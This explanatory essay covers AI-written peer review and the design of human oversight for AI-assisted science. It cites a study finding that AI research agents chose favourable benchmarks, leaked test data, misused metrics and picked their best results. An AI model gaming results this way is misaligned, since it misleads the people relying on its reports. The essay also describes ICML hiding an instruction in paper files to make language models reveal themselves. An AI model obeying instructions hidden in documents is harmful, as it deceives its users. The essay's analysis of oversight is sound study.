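Reviewers seem to rate AI-written papers lower on average. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran AI-detection software sold by the company Pangram on about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Papers in which the software detected more AI-generated text tended to receive lower scores. Reviewers may have recognised weaker research or disliked the style.

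Some organisers no longer want to leave the problem to reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) required position papers, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially written by people, because AI-written submissions put peer review at risk. An editorial in *Science*, *AI in scientific publishing (2026)*, complains that the human effort needed to check AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

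### Reviews written by AI

Emi also ran Pangram's software on the reviews. It classified 15,899 of them, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half.

The arithmetic is right. ICLR (2026) reports that its decisions drew on 76,139 reviews, and 15,899 is 20.9 per cent of that. But the conference has not confirmed the figure or published a percentage of its own. It ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated.

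The 21 per cent therefore depends on Pangram's detector. Emi tested it on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and it did not classify any of them as fully AI-generated. A large number of false positives is therefore unlikely, though this was the company's own test. The detector also cannot show who judged the paper, since a reviewer might read it closely, make notes and have a model write them up.

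Emi argues that many reviewers also let AI judge the papers. If they had used AI only for the wording, the scores should have been the same, but fully AI-generated reviews gave an average of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The difference is suggestive, but reviewers who used AI may have been more lenient or less expert to begin with.

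ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, caught some reviewers using language models without relying on writing style. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file, telling any language model that read it to include two phrases in the review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by chance. This caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They had written 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total. ICML rejected 497 papers because someone reviewing in return for the paper's submission had broken the rule.

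That 1 per cent is a minimum. The trap worked only on people who gave the whole file to a model and copied its answer with little editing, and ICML counted only reviewers who had promised not to use AI. Some of them may have found AI too tempting with a deadline approaching.

These AI-generated reviews seem to have been less useful than human ones, though the evidence is indirect. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation (2026)* looks at 1,850 ICLR papers that had at least two human and two AI-generated reviews. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores rank the accepted one higher about 80 per cent of the time and the AI scores about 75 per cent. But the people who made the decisions had been told which reviews looked AI-generated, and may have ignored them. In that case the human scores would predict the decisions better even if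 both kinds of review were equally good.

A purpose-built system can do much better than a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot. AAAI openly tried one at its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale (2026)* reports that in 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey collected opinions and did not measure accuracy directly, but many respondents knew the papers well.

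### How the machine's answer changes the judge

People who have seen an AI system's answer no longer judge its work independently. They may accept the answer instead of checking it, which is called automation bias. Even if they do check, they may stay close to the first answer they saw, which is called anchoring. Suppose an AI system reports that its routes save delivery vans 8 per cent of their fuel. An engineer checking that number may look for reasons why it should be 7 or 9, when she might have got 3 if she had started from the fuel receipts.

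Ding and colleagues describe a large experiment in which people treated an AI system as an authority on what would happen. Participants restricted their own choices and gave up guaranteed rewards, and kept doing so even when the system's predictions failed. The experiment didn't involve checking research, but a reviewer who regards a model as an authority could also keep trusting it after it has been wrong.

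People can also rely too little on good advice from AI, as those who overestimated their own ability did in another experiment that Ding and colleagues cite. Warnings do not necessarily help with either too much or too little reliance. People whom researchers asked to look for a model's weaknesses trusted it less overall, rather than only when it was wrong. Explanations from the model improved people's judgement only under some conditions.

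Even a careful reviewer can look in the wrong place. In one study, people guided a coding agent but saw only what its programs produced, not the code. The agent never fully completed a task this way, but it began to succeed once the feedback also drew on the code. The output wasn't enough because many different bugs can produce the same wrong result. If the van program reports a route that is 10 kilometres too long, the total alone doesn't show whether the cause is an old map, a repeated address or a mistake in adding up.

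### Losing the skill to check

Relying on AI may also leave people less able to check its work later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* summarises the best-known experiment, by Shen and Tamkin. Professional software engineers had to learn a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. Engineers who do badly on the quiz will probably be worse at spotting mistakes in code that uses the library.

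Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

How people used the assistant may explain the difference. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who delegated the work learned less than those who stayed engaged with it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

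Two other studies suggest the same. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available, then without it again. Those who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more, and how often they asked for help made no clear difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On (2026)* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite competitions. Those competitions ban AI, and may select people who use it to practise more rather than less.

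None of these studies tested scientists who review research, and most were short. Still, they make it plausible that a researcher who has always had AI do the statistics will be bad at judging them. That matters if a scientific community has to keep the skills to contest the claims it accepts, as *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues.

### A human check has an error rate too

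Developers of AI research agents often offer a "human in the loop" as a safeguard, meaning that a person approves the work at some point. Ding and colleagues argue that this person is another stage of checking, and that somebody has to establish how reliable that stage is, just as they would for software. Otherwise a wrong result can get through and appear to have been verified by a person.

Most systems record only whether the reviewer approved each result, which is not enough to tell a good reviewer from a useless one. Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 100 results, 10 of which are invalid.

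| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Results approved | 90 | 90 |
| Invalid results rejected | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Valid results rejected | 1 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Share of approved results that are wrong | 1.1% | 10% |

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show how well they detect errors. If 10 out of 100 results are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 10 approves 90 per cent. Another reviewer might also approve 90 per cent, but if 9 of the 90 approved results are wrong, they did no better than someone rejecting 10 at random. To find out which kind of reviewer they have, developers need some results whose correctness they already know.

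Ding and colleagues conclude that a human check is useful only if the person can see the part of the work where errors occur, trusts the system about as much as it deserves, and has a measured record of telling good results from bad. This seems right, though it applies equally to an AI checker. But an unmeasured human check is not necessarily worthless. The BMJ's reviewers missed about 70 per cent of the major errors, but they caught some that a journal with no reviewers, and nothing in their place, would have missed.

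### People and AI together

A person and an AI system can do better together than either would alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose a reviewer finds 30 per cent of the errors in a paper and an AI system finds 60 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 72 per cent. But if the reviewer reads the AI system's list of errors first and doesn't look for others, the total is only 60 per cent.

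The reviews of *Nature*-family papers suggest that people and AI notice different things. A human and an AI reviewer made the same criticism only 5.1 per cent of the time, and the scientists judged 81.8 per cent of the criticisms that only AI had raised to be correct. Three AI reviewers covered 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but only 46 per cent of the specific criticisms. Replacing the whole human panel would have lost about half of its criticisms, while adding an AI reviewer would have contributed new, mostly valid ones.

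Combining human and AI scores also seems to help. For the 1,850 ICLR papers, the average of all the reviews ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the human reviews and 75 per cent for the AI reviews. Some of that gain comes from averaging more reviews.

The clearest case of people and AI together making better decisions than either alone comes from a large study that Ding and colleagues cite. Instead of recommending one action, the AI system ruled out the options it rated poor and left the person to choose among the rest. With a single recommendation, a person has to guess when to overrule the system. Here the system's design determined which choices were left to the person, but someone would still have to test whether the same approach works for judging research.

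ICLR used both software and people to look for invented references in its 2026 submissions. Software compared the references in more than 19,000 papers with databases and a web search, which would have taken people far too long. It also flagged many real references, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore reviewed the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all by hand. The conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could still appeal.

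## If AI checks better than people, why keep human judges?

Even if AI systems checked scientific claims more accurately than experts do, there would still be reasons to keep human judges, though none that require a person to check every result. People may want to understand what scientists discover. They may need to notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems. They may also want to decide for themselves which questions matter and what to do with the answers. The need to catch failures would become much weaker if people could establish that AI systems are reliable and aligned, meaning that they do what people intend, but the other two reasons would remain.

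### A less accurate checker can still help

Suppose an AI checker misjudges 10 claims in every 1,000, an expert misjudges 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the expert makes the final decision, mistakes rise from 10 to 100. So when only accuracy matters, giving people the final say makes the results worse.

The expert's judgements can still be useful for showing which of the AI checker's verdicts to re-examine. The two will disagree about 108 of the 1,000 claims, because the expert has misjudged 99 of them and the AI checker has misjudged the other 9. Someone who examines those 108 closely enough to find the right answers will catch 9 of the AI checker's 10 mistakes.

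Keeping human judges becomes less worthwhile as the AI checker improves. If the checker misjudges only one claim in 100,000, someone would have to examine about 11,000 disagreements between it and the human judges to catch one of its mistakes. A second AI checker with different weaknesses would probably be cheaper.

### What science is for

Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, look for reasons to keep human judges that would not fade in this way. They assume that AI does the main work of science better than people, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less effort, but not that it is aligned. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly and never explains its answers. If it supplied a vaccine, people should use it. But someone would still have to decide what to ask next, and nobody could carry on the work if the oracle disappeared.

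They conclude that one essential aim of science is lasting, collective human understanding that serves human goals. This understanding lasts only if each generation teaches the next. It is collective in that no single person has to understand everything, as long as the knowledge is spread among people who can check and challenge it.

Heidari and Mohseni use "understanding" to mean being able to explain a claim, challenge it, and keep doing the work without depending on a particular AI system. They worry more about the last two abilities, because people can often follow an AI system's result once they have it.

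They propose that researchers delegate a task to AI only if it passes a test with two parts:

- The scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
- Accountable people still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human goals.

Under this test, people can delegate a lot of work when repeating it would teach them little. An AI system could rerun the delivery-van method on past orders, or do the literature search for a review article while researchers do the synthesis. People can delegate much less in ethnography, where a researcher learns about people by spending time with them. Replacing the researcher would change the research, because that relationship is the method.

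One difficulty is that the first part of the test concerns a whole community, while researchers make decisions individually. A field loses almost nothing if one laboratory lets AI do all its statistics, but if every laboratory does, the field may lose its statistical skill without any single decision having caused the loss. Heidari and Mohseni judge a practice by whether it moves the community towards or away from these abilities. This is sensible guidance for a university or a funder, but it gives an individual researcher with a deadline little reason to limit their use of AI.

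### Verified and understood findings

A finding can be verified long before anyone can explain it, as with the AI-generated proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis from November 2026. The hypothesis describes where the zeros of the zeta function and its relatives lie. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) write in *The Socratic PAUSE* that independent researchers reported compiling it within hours, but that understanding it may take years. Mathematicians can already use the theorem, but until they understand the proof they cannot tell which of its ideas would help with other problems.

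Heidari and Mohseni argue that a verified finding is only potential progress until people can explain it, criticise it and build on it. Other philosophers count every new piece of knowledge as progress, and a patient whose new drug works would probably agree with them.

If AI systems verify findings faster than people can study them, the share that people understand will fall. This is not necessarily a loss, because people may still understand more findings than before. For example, people who used to understand all 100 of a field's new findings each year might now understand 150 out of 1,000. Which findings they understand matters more than the share. Heidari and Mohseni would start with those whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect what people decide to pursue. They would also ask researchers to state in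 their papers which AI results nobody can yet explain.

A lack of understanding is different from verification debt. *Managing Verification Debt*, by Celik and Al-Hashimi, defines this debt as checking that remains undone on a claim someone already relies on. Suppose an AI system suggests that a van's fuel use is proportional to the distance it drives. There is no debt while the engineers are only discussing the idea. The debt begins when they use it to calculate savings, and it grows when the company sets next year's prices using those savings. The assumption may be true, but nobody has shown that it is, and by then people may have forgotten where it came from.

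Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that the comparison with debt has a limit. A borrower can pay off a loan, but scientists can never establish everything beyond doubt, and research would stop if they tried. Celik and Al-Hashimi therefore want researchers to check whatever the next important decision depends on, or to accept the remaining risk openly.

An AI checker that was better than people could clear most verification debt by doing the outstanding checks. It could also write explanations, but people would still have to study them before they understood anything.

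### Which reasons depend on doubts about AI

The simplest reason Heidari and Mohseni give for preserving human understanding is that it is valuable in itself. A person can know that a theorem is true because someone told them, but they understand it only if they can follow it themselves. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, adds that a world with unlimited correct mathematics and almost nobody able to understand it would lose the curiosity, frustration and excitement of mathematical life. However good AI became, this would still be a good reason for some people to go on doing science, but it doesn't show that they should have the power to approve or reject results, or that taxpayers should fund many of them.

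Understanding is also useful, because people who understand a system can anticipate, diagnose and correct its failures. An AI system that has been accurate so far may be wrong in a new field, or may pursue goals that people don't share. Koberda compares experts to airline pilots, since an autopilot can do much of the flying but airlines still employ people who can take over.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would weaken if AI were reliable and aligned. But somebody would have to establish that it is, using a check that does not rely entirely on the AI systems being checked, so human experts would be needed at least until that was done. Even afterwards, a war or a company's collapse could make a reliable system unavailable, so a society might want to keep some experts in reserve, though it would not need them to review every paper.

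Heidari and Mohseni's remaining reason for keeping human judges is self-government, which requires that a society's members can decide together what to pursue. They argue that even if an AI system could predict an election result with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting. They think research priorities likewise get their authority from people deliberating about them.

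One objection is that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little public input, so an AI system with accurate information about what the public wants might serve it better. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that collects people's preferences and proposes research plans. But they think the current lack of input is a reason to involve more people, and that people should keep real authority to reject the proposals.

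The election analogy works well for choices about values, such as how much to spend on rare diseases, but not for factual questions, since nobody should vote on whether a proof is correct. Yet choices about values also depend on facts. If residents vote on whether to allow delivery drones, and nobody can challenge the AI system's claims about noise and accidents, whoever controls the system may control the vote. Self-government therefore requires that some people be able to contest factual claims, even if they rarely need to.

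A more radical objection is that AI systems that explain and criticise claims could count as members of the scientific community. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this would not give people any understanding. Their reply is true, but it will persuade only people who already accept human understanding as the aim. They also accept that communities decide who counts as a member and who can bear responsibility, and that these decisions have changed before.

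### When understanding delays a cure

The most serious objection to this approach is that it could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and an AI system finds a treatment that would save half of them. If doctors waited a year for scientists to work out how the treatment works, 50,000 people it would have saved would die. Doctors don't usually wait for a full explanation before using a treatment. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding it.

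Human involvement can also introduce mistakes. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* discusses systems that form a hypothesis, test it and start the next experiment without waiting for a person. It argues that, with sufficient safeguards, such systems could reduce human bias, limit the spread of errors and make science more objective. If AI is more accurate than experts, letting them overrule it at any stage creates a risk that they will reject a correct result.

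Heidari and Mohseni reply that patients don't have to wait for an explanation. A treatment that has passed clinical trials can go to patients while scientists study why it works, with a note in the record that nobody understands this yet. This answers the objection about the 50,000 deaths, because the delay that led to them was unnecessary.

They also argue that people who use something they don't understand lose the ability to anticipate its consequences. This reply is weaker because they assume the system is better than any expert, and such a system might also be better at predicting side effects.

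Even if patients get every treatment as soon as it is found, Heidari and Mohseni's test would still slow the search for new ones. It restricts how researchers look for treatments, and people who are explaining an old cure are not looking for a new one. Heidari and Mohseni admit this, and they would let researchers leave the investigation and interpretation, but not the choice of goals, entirely to AI if the stakes were exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives had agreed democratically, the researchers disclosed it, and explaining the results later was made a priority.

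Much depends on what counts as "exceptional". A new pandemic would clearly qualify, but cancer kills about ten million people every year. If cancer qualifies too, the exception will cover much of medicine, and if it doesn't, someone has to explain to patients why their case is less urgent.

### Scientists already rely on work they cannot check

Another objection is that science has always depended on people believing things they cannot check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a physics paper by 99 people, who measured how often a beam of light produces particles containing charm quarks. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took another 50. The physicists went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. One group spent some 60 person-years analysing about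 a third of the data.

No one person could have done all this, and many of the 99 authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Hardwig concludes that a person can reasonably believe a claim without having the evidence, if they have good reason to think someone else has it. He adds that thinking for oneself can even be irrational, because an amateur's opinion is less likely to be right than an expert's. He leaves open whether each physicist knows the result or only the group does.

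If this is right, refusing to believe a more accurate AI system would be as unreasonable as a patient refusing to believe a cardiologist because of an evening's reading. Hardwig allows exceptions for experts who are lying or have an interest in the outcome, which for AI is the problem of alignment.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that someone understands each part of the physics experiment, and others can question that person. If nobody understands an AI system's result, there is nobody to question. Hardwig also says that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. But his argument doesn't show that this has to be a human, and an AI system that has analysed the data might have the evidence too.

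Other philosophers think people can rely on a system nobody understands if they have shown that it is reliable. In *Of opaque oracles*, Ortmann (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. No one can follow how it arrives at a prediction, but researchers can test its reliability empirically. Juan Durán similarly argues that an algorithm's reliability is enough to justify its output, and he counts expert competence and research cultures among the signs of reliability. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) accepts that AlphaFold's untested predictions are scientific knowledge and gives up the idea that such knowledge must be transparent.

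Heidari and Mohseni grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they treat understanding as a separate aim, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. For example, a biologist with a well-tested prediction of a protein's shape has good reason to use it, and probably knows the shape, without understanding why the protein folds that way.

Ortmann's argument also still requires people, because it holds only if trustworthy researchers have tested the system properly. A good record on ordinary proteins does not show that the system is reliable on very unusual ones, so somebody has to test it again when its use changes, although this is much less work than checking every prediction.

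A related objection is that scientists lose understanding all the time. Few could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the past somebody else, such as the software's developers, usually still understood the work. Even the computer proof of the four-colour theorem followed a strategy that people designed. AI can take over a task without anyone still understanding it, and can also take over the checking that would let people notice this loss.

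### Who answers for a mistake?

People also want someone to answer for a scientific claim. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, builds on a distinction between trust and reliance. A climber relies on a rope but trusts a partner, who can betray that trust by being careless. Scientists cannot repeat all their colleagues' work, so they have to trust each other to be honest and careful. Koskinen argues that they cannot trust an AI system in this sense because it cannot take responsibility, and that nobody can take full responsibility on its behalf because nobody fully understands how it works.

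In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) argues that Koskinen's standard is too demanding. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although they don't fully understand the child's brain. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may not be what led them to it. Peters thinks developers can take responsibility for a system by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it works reliably. Koskinen's standard could even excuse companies from responsibility for their products.

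Peters is right that responsibility doesn't require complete understanding, but it does require some control, and a person who only signs off an AI system's work may have very little. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* describes a hypothetical scientist who gives a project to a chief AI agent. Over two weeks, the agent directs other agents and robots, hires a few people for jobs the robots can't do, and drafts a paper. The scientist reads it, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it. Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, argue that human control must mean more than approval at the end. They want the questions, choices, interpretations and conclusions to be people's own.

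Whether accountability requires a human judge depends on its purpose. If it is meant to compensate people for harm and discourage carelessness, a court can make the company that runs the system pay, as it would the maker of a faulty car. Blaming a scientist for an error that no human could have detected would not improve the next paper. If the purpose is to have someone who can explain the claim and reply to critics, that person has to understand it, and a company's insurance cannot replace that understanding.

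Accountability matters most when someone has to act on uncertain evidence. *In the room but not on the byline*, an essay by a clinician and journal editor, argues that AI cannot, at least for now, weigh competing values or decide when evidence is strong enough to act on. A more accurate system could estimate that a drug has a 70 per cent chance of working. Whether that chance is high enough to justify taking the drug depends on the side effects the patient is willing to risk, and the patient should have a say in that decision however accurate the estimate is.

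### Can an AI system justify its own claims?

Celik and Al-Hashimi say that AI can help justify a scientific claim but cannot provide the final justification for its own claims. They add that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. If this were true in principle, human judges would be necessary however good AI became.

No source can prove that it is reliable just by saying so, because that statement is only as reliable as the source. This applies to people too, which is why scientists ask other laboratories to repeat their experiments. A claim therefore needs an outside check, but that doesn't mean a person has to provide it. Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend sources, tests and observations as outside checks. An AI system can run a test, and an instrument such as a thermometer gives the same reading whoever uses it.

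Their point about agreement among models mostly concerns present reliability, because it depends on current models tending to make the same mistakes. If developers built systems whose mistakes were unrelated, agreement among them would be good evidence, just as it is among people.

The claim that AI cannot give the final justification is better understood as a claim about responsibility than about what AI can establish. If a second AI system checks the first and a third checks the second, somebody eventually has to decide to stop. Putting a person at the end settles who has the authority to decide and who will answer for the decision. It doesn't make the result certain, because one could still ask who checks the person.

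Celik and Al-Hashimi expect that future AI may reduce the burden of checking. They would still have people judge whether a formal statement captures the intended problem and when to rely on an AI system's output. The first judgement needs a person mainly when the problem is new.

### What human scientists would do

The Transmitter essay *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* lists five roles for people and when each might end.

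| Role | People will do it until |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions | AI knows better than people which questions people want answered |
| Making vague ideas precise | AI is better at this kind of reasoning |
| Doing experiments by hand | Robots are better at physical work |
| Checking that conclusions follow from the data | Readers trust AI more than people to separate truth from hype |
| Picking out what is worth reading | Readers trust AI's recommendations more |

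The essay compares scientists to textile workers in the Industrial Revolution. Machines ruined the hand spinners in the 1760s, but the cheap yarn gave hand weavers several good decades before power looms replaced them as well. Pure mathematicians may be like the spinners and experimental biologists like the weavers. The essay suggests the biologists could have 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks before AI replaces them.

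Every role in the table ends when AI becomes better or when readers trust it more. Heidari and Mohseni would accept this for much of the checking, but not for choosing questions. An AI system might correctly predict that the delivery company wants the shortest routes. But it is still up to the residents of a quiet street to argue about whether they should put up with a hundred vans a day, even if the system could guess what they would decide.

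Nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a question or just accepted the top suggestion on an AI system's list, so Heidari and Mohseni propose requirements that others can test. A named researcher should be accountable for each question and each conclusion, give reasons for them, and have real power to reject what the AI system proposes. In peer review, AI would do the mechanical checks, while a reviewer whose name the editor knows would have to understand the central argument.

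Some of the assumptions researchers approve are factual, such as how much fuel a van uses on a hill, and a better AI system would be better at judging these. Others involve values, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would be expensive. A researcher who approves those needs to understand the method well enough to see where the value judgement is.

Explaining machine results, which Koberda calls digestion, could become a large part of research. Mathematicians usually simplify a proof, prove the theorem in other ways, and connect it to other results. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for this work and universities to give credit for it. An AI system may eventually write better explanations than any mathematician, but people would still have to study them and find out whether they can use the ideas themselves.

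*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* concludes that some people must stay employed in research to preserve human understanding and control. That could mean far fewer researchers than today. A field might need only enough experts to explain its most important findings, test its AI systems and train successors, and that number need not grow as more papers are published.

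### Training experts when machines do the routine work

Researchers have traditionally learned to judge results by producing their own. If AI does the routine work, students may never get that practice. Experiments suggest that people learn less from a task when they delegate it to AI.

A doctoral thesis used to be good evidence of its author's ability. As Koberda points out, someone who had proved a strong original theorem almost certainly had technical skill, persistence and some judgement. Now that AI can help prove theorems, the thesis may be much weaker evidence. Koberda wants doctoral programmes to develop what he calls intellectual agency, which includes choosing worthwhile problems, recognising wrong arguments and rejecting bad suggestions from people or machines. These abilities require technical knowledge, so learning to manage a team of AI agents is not enough. He proposes that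 students train both with and without AI, and warns against handing work to AI too early.

Heidari and Mohseni suggest a similar order. Until senior researchers judged them competent, students would choose questions, read the main literature, carry out methods, find their own errors and interpret their own results without AI. They could then delegate more. The order matters most for skills students will later need to judge a machine's work. A student who has worked out why a routing guarantee fails on one-way streets will know to look for similar assumptions in the next proof.

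AI can also help with the teaching. *Managing Verification Debt* describes a student, a supervisor and AI agents working together. The agents adapt explanations to the student's level and set questions that expose unstated assumptions. The supervisor decides whether a student who answers poorly lacks knowledge, doesn't know a term, or has a good reason to disagree.

Universities cannot reliably detect whether a student used AI at home, so Heidari and Mohseni would test what the student can do in person. Examiners could ask for an oral defence of the methods, a live analysis of data, or a critique of an unfamiliar paper. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest asking how a conclusion would change if one of the claims behind it were false. A student who has only read the finished argument will find that hard to answer.

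Such training is slow, and students who do it will compete for jobs with others who let AI write more papers. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want universities to stop rewarding the number of papers and to judge supervisors partly by what their former students go on to do. They also want funders to treat time spent on mentoring as a legitimate cost of research.

It is also unclear how long senior researchers will be able to judge who is competent. Most of today's supervisors learned their fields before AI could do the work, so they know what it takes to do it unaided. Their successors will have learned partly with AI and may set a lower standard without noticing.

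## How should oversight of AI-assisted research be designed?

Good oversight would run automatic checks on every claim and reserve human review for the claims that would do the most harm if wrong. It would also give reviewers a record of how the AI system got its result, because serious mistakes may not be visible in the finished paper. Researchers have proposed several such designs but have mostly tested the parts rather than whole systems.

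### What reviewers can inspect today

Ding and colleagues examined what developers of AI research systems publish. They screened 125 papers and read the full text about each of the 24 working systems they could assess in detail.

| What the developers disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Where people step in | 21 | 88% |
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 | 67% |
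| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 | 38% |

An execution trace is a log of what the agent did. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so running the program again with the same seed repeats them. If an engineer reruns the delivery-van program without its seed and gets routes that are 3 per cent shorter instead of the reported 5, the engineer can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or to a mistake in the paper.

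All nine novelty checks were automated literature searches, and none of the developers documented checking the answer independently. The low share of systems with novelty checks is partly harmless, since at least three of the 24 only review papers or write software and have no discovery to check.

When developers write that an agent "revises its hypotheses", a reviewer should ask what it tests them against. Nine of the systems use their results to decide what to do next. Seven of these rely on an internal measure, such as a benchmark score or an AI reviewer's rating. Another learns from its results, according to its developers, but they have not published evidence of how. Only CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, uses a physical measurement to choose its next experiment.

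Ding and colleagues warn that some of these figures are rough, because one person did all the coding. A second person then coded ten of the systems, and the two agreed 90 per cent of the time on what developers had released, 60 per cent on novelty checks and on selection, and 50 per cent on how autonomous a system was. The 38 per cent for seeds and traces is therefore more reliable than the 38 per cent for novelty checks. The second coder saw only abstracts, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information. With so few systems, each one changes a figure by about four percentage points. Nobody tested whether the published code runs, so a reviewer could probably rerun fewer than 83 per cent of the systems.

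Traces matter because they expose errors that are hard to see in a paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a study of two AI research systems by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, which identified four problems: choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and picking the best results afterwards. Readers could easily miss all four in the finished papers, and detecting them required the logs and code.

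### A checklist for authors

Ding and colleagues propose a checklist of eight disclosures based on their audit. They measured how often developers make the first five, but not the last three.

| Disclosure | Problem it should expose | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | Hidden human work | A list of the points |
| Code | A run nobody can repeat | Code that runs, with its data and settings |
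| Seeds or traces | A run nobody can repeat | A record complete enough to reconstruct the run |
| Novelty check | Old results presented as new | The method, and an independent check of a sample |
| Attempts and selection | Reporting only the luckiest result | The number of attempts and the selection rule |
| Source and tuning of the rival method | An unfairly weak comparison | Where it came from and how much tuning it received |
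| Independence of the reviewer | A system approving its own work | A checker separate from the generator |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Choosing the question to suit the result | A dated record |

The number of attempts is easy to leave out of a report and can change what a result means. Suppose a useless change to the van method has a one-in-twenty chance of looking 5 per cent better on past orders. If an agent tries 40 such changes independently, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will look that good. A reader who sees only the winning version can't tell how many others were tried.

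But a completed checklist only helps someone else check the work. It also depends on honest answers, and *Toward an Engineering of Science* (Ma, 2026) cites a large study which found that journals' AI policies have not led to reliable disclosure. For the checklist to work, editors probably have to rerun the code for at least some papers.

### Prompts, transcripts and training data

*The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) proposes much stricter disclosure. Under its proposal, scientists who credit a discovery to an AI system's reasoning should publish the code that trained the model, its training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full log of prompts and responses. The training data would show whether the answer was already there. The model is needed because companies keep updating their models, and without a saved copy even the original team may be unable to repeat its work.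 The log would show how much of the idea came from the people writing the prompts.

Mossel's example is a study in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. Mossel praises the choice of problems and the time limit, but objects that the team did not publish the full history of prompts and failures or the total computing used.

Mossel's conditions would rule out claims about almost every leading commercial model, because developers keep these models and their data private. The conditions are also more useful for deciding who deserves credit than for deciding whether a result is true. A proof that Lean accepts is equally valid with or without a transcript. A transcript would help more with ART, the pattern in viral DNA, because biologists disagree about how much Anthropic's scientists directed the search.

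Failed attempts weaken the evidence for a claim only when a success could be due to luck, as with the 40 versions of the van method. A valid proof is still valid after a thousand failed ones. But anyone deciding whether to use the system needs to know about the failures, because they show how likely it is to succeed on the next problem.

### Three depths of review

People cannot read everything that AI research agents produce, so Mo proposes three levels of review. Software would check every result for consistency, format and basic statistics. People would inspect a random sample and anything the software flags, and would fully review only the claims with the highest stakes.

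Mo also wants checkpoints where an agent must stop until a person has reviewed its work: when it moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis, when it has used a set amount of computing, when its output looks unusual, or when its confidence falls below a set level. The last trigger is the weakest, because an agent that is confidently wrong will never set it off. Limits on computing avoid this problem because they don't depend on the agent's confidence.

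Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter review, and new uses would get heavier review. A named person would be responsible for verifying each AI contribution. Mo rejects leaving all the checking to AI, because somebody would then have to verify the AI checkers. That is a good reason for people to test the checkers, but not to review everything they approve.

### Deciding what to check first

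*The Verification Bottleneck: Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science* proposes using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which claims people should check first.

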